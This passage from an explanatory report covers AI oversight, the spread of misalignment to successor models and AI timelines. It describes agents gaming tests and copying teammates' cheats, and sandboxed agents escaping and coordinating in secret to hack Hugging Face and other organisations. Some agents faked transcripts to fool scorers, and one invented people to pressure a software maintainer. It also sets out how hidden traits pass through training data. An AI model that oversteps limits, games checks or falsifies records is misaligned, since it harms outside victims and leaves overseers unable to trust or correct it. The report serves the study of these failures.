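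The percentages already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Using more intermediate models makes each check easier but adds more checks that can fail. Suppose the odds favour the overseer ten to one when the players are equally capable, and skill at the game rises at the same rate as general ability. If the system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, a single check has a 50% chance of success. With one model halfway between them, each of the two checks has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three models in between, each of the four checks has an 85% chance, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the game favoured neither side to begin with, one check would succeed 9% of the time and two would both succeed only 6% of the time. Adding overseers therefore helps only when checking is already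 easier than deceiving.

Engels and colleagues also define a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of permanent failure, the half-life is 69 rounds. That is about 34 years if a new generation arrives every six months, but less than three years if one arrives every two weeks.

The games differ greatly from an AI designing its successor. The models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and each played a short game with fixed rules. An AI that builds its successor might be able to alter the overseer. The calculation also does not account for faults that overseers might share with the systems they check.

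Later work has concentrated on debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weak judge gives a stronger model better training feedback after hearing a debate than after seeing only the answer or hearing a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. If its result holds widely, experiments that use weak models as stand-ins for people may underestimate how much debate would help people. Human-judged debate would then be useful for a few important decisions, though not for everything that automated researchers produce.

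### Traits that pass through training data

A successor might inherit a fault by learning from examples of bad behaviour, which developers can try to filter out. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that filtering may not be enough, because of an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a teacher model in a prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only correctly formatted numbers and train a student model on them, without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that the same procedure can pass on misaligned and unsafe behaviour.

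The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting out as the same model. *Trait-Direction Drift* found much weaker transfer between different models, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal layout could then match those numbers by learning the same shift, which would also give it the teacher's preference.

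Nief and colleagues think the effect is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. In one of their experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, compared with 9% before training. With different instructions, the figure fell to about 1%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. Companies that build leading models can afford to train all the parameters, so they may be less exposed. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since shown subliminal learning on seven new tasks and proposes a way to find an inherited trait without knowing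 in advance what it is.

The need for a shared starting point gives limited protection. A company that trains each successor from scratch would mostly avoid passing on hidden traits this way, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that developers often get better results by starting a student from its teacher's parameters. Repeatedly improving one model also preserves the shared starting point. Hidden traits could therefore pass most easily through the same small steps that make each new system easier to study.

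AI agents may choose such a recipe by themselves. A LessWrong post, *AIs finetune their own leader a barking simpleton*, describes agents that were assigned to train a leader for their group. Their first leader, a small model, could send a chat message but do little else. They then switched to a larger model, Kimi K2.6, and trained it by prompting an existing copy of Kimi to act like the leader they wanted. Subliminal learning works best in this arrangement, but none of the agents' training sets had more than 89 examples, and nobody was testing for hidden traits.

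Ordinary text can also influence a successor, even if the two models don't share a starting point. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what a model reads about AI during its initial training affects how well aligned it becomes, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* summarizes that paper as finding that invented documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI may make them behave better. AI systems will have more of this influence as they write more of the text their successors learn from.

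In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers used a prompt to give the teacher the trait, and the teacher had no plan to pass it on. The student was usually no more capable than the teacher. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* notes, this research also covers only one round of training. So it doesn't show whether a trait would grow or fade over many generations.

### How cheating spreads among agents

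Bad behaviour can also spread between AI agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as stated. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

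Some agents cheated without first seeing an example. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a condition without that sentence. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, even though their instructions still prohibited cheating.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

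The habit did not always persist. Among agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of the comparison group. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

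Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the task or the version. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

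These agents were not building a successor, and nothing they saw changed their parameters. But automated researchers already work in teams that share code and results, as the agents in both Anthropic studies did. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run, the agents closed 17% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 23%. Developers will therefore want to keep shared records, and a cheat recorded there could end up in the next model's training data. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misalignment, and suggests that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Much alignment research has no such tests, though. A simpler precaution would be to delete rejected cheats from the record before other agents can read them, but Vaid hasn't tested whether that stops cheats from spreading.

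## Incidents in which AI systems acted outside their limits

In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cheated together on a far larger scale and reached another company's computers. Several smaller incidents became known that summer. A case report can prove that something is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often it happens. Most of these reports also come from the organisations whose limits failed.

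### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Tens of thousands of agents worked on separate tasks in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. From 8 July, agents got around both limits. They turned a shared internal server into a message board, went online, found login credentials that other people had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

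Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software had connected the early signals but failed to alert the staff on duty, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). The company locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know whose AI was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its part in them the next day.

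The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs. OpenAI didn't notice the attack for another week, so it can't have ended the runs in response to the attack.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

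### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier.

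The agents cooperated closely. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' scores. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% quickly joined in. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats the episode as days of sustained, coordinated work, and describes an experiment that gave similar agents a problem worth solving. A company would want automated researchers to have the same persistence and teamwork that made these agents dangerous.

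Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, and none that tried to do so.

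At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of an agent's actions. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. The same method could also mislead people, who rely on transcripts to learn what agents did.

The investigators relied on an AI model whose work they could not fully check. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked samples by hand but expect they missed some errors.

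Others have since reproduced the beginning of the incident under controlled conditions. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that couldn't finish a task again asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The replication covers only this first step, not an attack on another company.

### Whether people lost control

People did not lose control in the strict sense, because once they understood what was happening, they could revoke the agents' access, stop the tests and quarantine the research model. OpenAI also delayed other training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The disruption was expensive but fell far short of extreme harm.

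Control includes the ability to learn what AI systems are doing, and at OpenAI this ability failed for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier round of the same test. They identified the improvised message board but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders of the response still didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

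OpenAI had the information and the power to stop the June run before the attack began, but the people who had seen the signs did not treat them as a reason to stop, and the run continued. The company has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The delay may also have affected the model. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. The agents that built the July message board came from a model trained while the first board was in use. This is the part of the incident most similar to the problem of successors, although one model carried a habit from training into testing, and no AI was training another.

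### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open.

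The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data, the most serious harm Anthropic found.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered that this might be a real attack, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
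- A newer research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic is cautious about interpreting this order as progress, because the three models faced different situations. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. People could have stopped these runs at any time but did not know they had a reason to.

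The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a security test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions by these agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

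Nine of those ten runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in total, a rate of about one in five. In Anthropic's much larger review, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. These rates come from very different tests, and neither is an estimate for ordinary use.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models, also tested by Irregular, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) includes Meta among the companies that disclosed incidents.

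The organisation running the test discovered the first unauthorised action after three days at AISI, 11 days at OpenAI even counting only from 8 July, and about three months in Anthropic's earliest case. Such delays add to the time a company needs to correct a faulty system before its successor arrives.

### Anthropic's alignment assessment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) By the end of August, it no longer thought operational faults were the whole explanation. In a preliminary assessment, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model may interpret evidence that it is on the real internet in a way that lets it keep believing it is in a simulation.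 The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established to what extent the models knew their targets were real.

Anthropic also tested whether bad training could produce such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked fictional companies. Neither the original model nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment is evidence that cheating in training can lead to such behaviour, but it used an unusually high concentration of faulty environments and doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents.

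The company had been trying to remove such environments since before the incidents, and by spring it was making new ones faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the alerts as false alarms. As with OpenAI's June alert, better detection would not have been enough unless people also believed the alerts.

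### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm. Companies run so many tests that even rare behaviour produces large numbers of incidents. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it couldn't pass any other way, so a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

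In one real incident, OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills also mentions a breach of an Australian government website, but *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report in The Record that doubts were growing about whether an OpenAI agent was responsible. Many cases remain unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether people found and stopped each one.

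Investigation has uncovered more of the problem at OpenAI. In July, according to Calcalist, a source told Reuters that further incidents found in OpenAI's review were limited and that none of the agents was believed to have left the company's network. By late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the review had gone more slowly than the company wanted, and OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models. If a person spent one hour examining each of 20,000 incidents, the review would take about ten years of full-time work. AI systems could do much of it, but the METR and Redwood investigation shows that their conclusions are hard to check.

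### Engineering faults or early warnings?

Some people see these incidents mainly as engineering faults. The experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) stressed the need for rigorous test environments, though they did not consider the two companies' cases equally serious. In *What "RSI" means*, Scribner (2026) reports that some people in the industry blame OpenAI and other companies for the incidents. Outside researchers also used Claude to break into OpenAI in July, which suggests that OpenAI's defences were weak against people too.

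According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off. OpenAI's tests partly support this view. The agents ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. In the same kind of test, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

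An attack is easier to detect after investigators have explained it, though, and the staff who investigated the June alert let the agents continue. OpenAI's monitors also depend on models' written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

The other view is that the incidents are early warnings of a loss of control. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agents did exactly what people worried about AI had predicted, in more ways at once than even Mowshowitz had considered. The strongest evidence for this view is that many agents recognised the limits of their task and crossed them anyway. Impossible tasks don't fully explain this behaviour, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

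The agents got out of their sandboxes through engineering faults, but alignment faults help explain why they then kept going. Closing the gaps in a sandbox is worthwhile, but an automated laboratory would run far more agents, and AI systems would build a growing share of the tasks and sandboxes. Some of those tasks would be broken, so the laboratory would need agents that stop when they can't finish a task by permitted means.

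The incidents are much weaker evidence about an AI that builds its successor. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of systems escaping containment, which is a different danger from poisoning the development of the next model. The agents were pursuing a test score in runs that would soon end, and many helped the others at the expense of their own chances. They also left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. An AI that had a lasting aim and could build it into a successor would have more reason to wait and leave no trace.

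The incident doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted correction. Some lost access to Hugging Face, but they thought the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. By agreement, the METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

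## Forecasts and expert surveys on how much time is left

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop their agents and repair their safeguards. Whether people will be ready for automated researchers depends partly on how soon those researchers arrive. Forecasters' dates differ by more than a decade, partly because they are predicting different things. For instance, AI might take over all the coding at an AI company years before it can do every job in the economy.

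### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reasons were that it would make other risks worse and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

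Most of the 25 expected AI to become very good at coding first and then at AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. Eleven brought up computing power as a possible limit, and 15 distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate. Sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

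To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, while sceptics said that companies have investors to impress. Some company researchers acknowledged that people who already believe in fast progress tend to join these companies. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about access to research-capable models, half expected companies to keep them for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release.

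The study doesn't count how many researchers expected which dates. It is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, and found many of those 25 through personal contacts or papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". The interviews are also more than a year old. One company researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months and would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. On that schedule, the horizon would have been about five hours in April 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

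### Extending the trend

Chan and colleagues extend METR's time-horizon trend to estimate that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They assume that the time horizon will keep doubling about every three months, as they think it has since 2024.

The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. Counting from April 2026, AI would reach 500 hours in July 2027 if each doubling took three months, in December 2027 if it took four, and in March 2029 if it took seven, the older rate. The mid-2028 estimate therefore allows for the trend to slow a little.

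The current time horizon is uncertain as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range can move a forecast date by more than a year. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that looked much too low to her, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier.

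It is also unclear how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a company's researchers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough even for coding, or whether any finite horizon would be.

### What the companies expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is not an estimate of probability, and ambitious targets help a company attract money and staff. OpenAI announced its "research intern" on schedule, but it decided for itself what counted as one. It could do the same in 2028, so outsiders will learn more from what the system can do than from whether OpenAI says it met the target.

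Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, using its own more precise definition of powerful AI, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He gives a 30% chance of this by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark says he holds this view reluctantly and bases it on public information. Anthropic benefits when investors believe that AI is improving quickly, but Clark also sees how the company's own research is changing. The forecast is about what a system could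 do, so it could come true at a company that still kept people in charge.

### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a forecast he wrote in 2021 reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the next four years, and co-author Eli Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute.

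Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, so it was never quite a forecast of the most likely date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the group's later updates show that his median has moved a good deal since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
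| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The rows cover three milestones, so only rows for the same milestone are directly comparable. Lifland's median for replacing software engineers also moved earlier in April, from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin recalls that short forecasts became more common in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that forecasts lengthened again later that year.

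*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The forecasters then made the opposite error. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that this has already happened. They all now expect the last milestone in the table to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

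They checked this by extending two sets of figures from Anthropic. Its figures for how much research AI does with only high-level supervision give late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods agree partly because they all rely on data from one company. METR's assessment, which influenced the forecasters most, is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be roughly what Greenblatt had expected this year, and most of the surprise would disappear.

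The group wants AI companies to pause or slow down, so an early date supports its case. But in 2025 it publicly changed its forecasts to later dates, even though this weakened its case. Its record is better evidence that the group is honest than that its forecasts are precise, since its central dates have moved by two years or more within a year and a half.

### Patel, Christiano and Erdil

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

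The main new argument is based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has been better at solving well-defined problems than at finding important new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want new concepts and theories. For example, Patel argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

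A weakness in this argument is that the mathematics results don't show whether persistence will help as much in AI research. A computer can check a proof with very little computation, but a training method may need a full-sized test. If AI companies can learn enough from small tests, persistence should help them as much as it helped in mathematics. Otherwise, AI systems will produce plausible ideas much faster than anyone can test them.

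Patel sells no AI models, though a podcaster benefits from a striking forecast. Changing one's mind in public also risks embarrassment, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls having spent about a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job held it back. But Patel's forecast isn't independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Thomas Larsen, who works there, helped with the essay, and both forecasts rely on the same METR assessment. They appeared three days apart and should count as little more than one forecast.

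Paul Christiano's forecast is more alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause work on more advanced AI, so the same caution about motives applies. Even his forecast leaves a two-in-three chance that no such system will exist by late 2027.

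Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel describes Erdil as giving around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo, the other guest, said above 50%. Erdil accepts that AI will keep improving but doubts that better AI can get enormous gains from a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. That fits Erdil's earlier work on computer chess, where the central estimate of r was below 1.

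Erdil has revised his forecast too. A 2025 podcast episode with him was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. AGI and full automation may not be the same milestone, but the change is large. Erdil works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so he has no obvious reason to prefer late dates. He has also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

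### How much time that leaves for safeguards

The date when AI automates research is only part of the calculation. People may also have some time while progress accelerates, but they need time to build safeguards:

window = time until research is automated + time the acceleration takes − time safeguards need

The result is how long people can wait before they start. A negative number means they should have started already. For the acceleration, we can use Chan and colleagues' worked example, in which progress is ten times as fast as today after 17 months. Safeguards can take years to set up, so three years is a reasonable figure to try.

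OpenAI's target of March 2028 is 15 months away, so the window is 15 + 17 − 36, or minus four months. A company or government that began today would finish four months after progress became ten times as fast. If research is automated in mid-2040, about 163 months away, the window is 163 + 17 − 36, or 144 months (12 years).

Some of the 17 months may not be usable. Lermen argues that AI might go from human level to strongly superhuman very quickly, and any safeguard that depends on the first AI researchers being trustworthy has to be ready before they take over the research. The table therefore also gives the window excluding the period of acceleration.

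| Time safeguards need | March 2028, with 17 months of acceleration | March 2028, without it | Mid-2040, with 17 months of acceleration | Mid-2040, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 months | 3 months | 14 years | 12.6 years |
| 3 years | 4 months too late | 21 months too late | 12 years | 10.6 years |
| 5 years | 28 months too late | 45 months too late | 10 years | 8.6 years |

In the 2028 case, how long safeguards take to set up matters more than anything forecasters disagree about within that case. A company could still install monitoring that takes a year, but a treaty or new inspection agency that takes five years would come far too late unless someone also slowed AI down. In the 2040 case, people would have time for all of these, even if the first attempt failed.

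Nobody knows which case is right, and it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely date. Suppose governments start a three-year programme today. Assuming 17 months of acceleration after AI automates research, they would finish too late if that automation happened before about July 2028. If Clark's 30% refers to the end of 2027 and the chance then rises evenly to 60% a year later, the chance of that is roughly 45%. Erdil's figures, which cover almost exactly the same three years, still imply a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion before the programme is finished. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a sensible plan in either case.

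### Would a later start be safer?

More time before AI research is automated should help, because people can use it to study AI systems, test safeguards and pass laws. But the world will also have more chips by then. If an intelligence explosion starts later, there could be more automated researchers and more experiments running from the first day, so the explosion might take less time.

Chip growth is fast enough to make this a serious objection. Lermen assumed that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) finds slower recent growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

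Suppose research speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, and everything else stays the same. If a one-year delay leaves developers with 2.5 times as many chips, the acceleration takes about 7 months instead of 17. People gain 12 months before it starts and lose about 10 during it, so the total time grows by only about two months. If the number of chips grows 3.3-fold during the year, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. A six-month delay gains no time even at the slower rate of chip growth.

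The objection is much weaker for long delays. More chips can shorten the acceleration by at most its full 17 months, so a two-year delay adds at least seven months. Waiting from March 2028 until mid-2040 adds more than ten years. The objection is also weaker if extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. If 2.5 times as many chips made research only 1.4 times as fast, the acceleration would take about 12 months, and a one-year delay would add about seven.

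Even when the total time is the same, some months are more useful than others. Before AI research is automated, people still do much of the work and can check a system before its successor arrives. A delay that replaces ten months of acceleration with ten months of ordinary progress therefore helps them if they use the time. But the acceleration that follows would be shorter, and they would have less warning and more AI researchers to oversee. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects this growth to slow.

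World totals for computing power are only a rough guide to what one developer could do. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could speed up more or less than the world totals suggest, depending on whether its share is growing or shrinking.

The speed of the acceleration also depends on why it starts late. If research stays hard to automate because AI needs more chips and real-world data than people expected, as Erdil thinks, the acceleration would probably be slow. If companies instead held back their software while chip factories kept running, unused computing power would build up and the acceleration could be very fast. A pause of less than a year might therefore gain little time unless it limited chips as well as software.

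## Evidence on whether science and the economy change first

AI may already run much of science and business by the time it takes over AI research, or it may have changed little outside the AI companies. If AI research accelerates first, people have to secure control of AI inside a few companies, with little public evidence. If science and the economy change first, people get more warning but may depend on AI too heavily to stop it.

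### The case that research comes first

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It compares the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with the growth of the amount of research AI could do, about 25-fold a year. AI's rate is so high because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the same computing power does about ten times as much work as it did a year earlier. If AI and people were doing equal amounts of research, the total would be about 13 times as large a year later. Human research growing at 4% a year would take about 65 years to grow that much.

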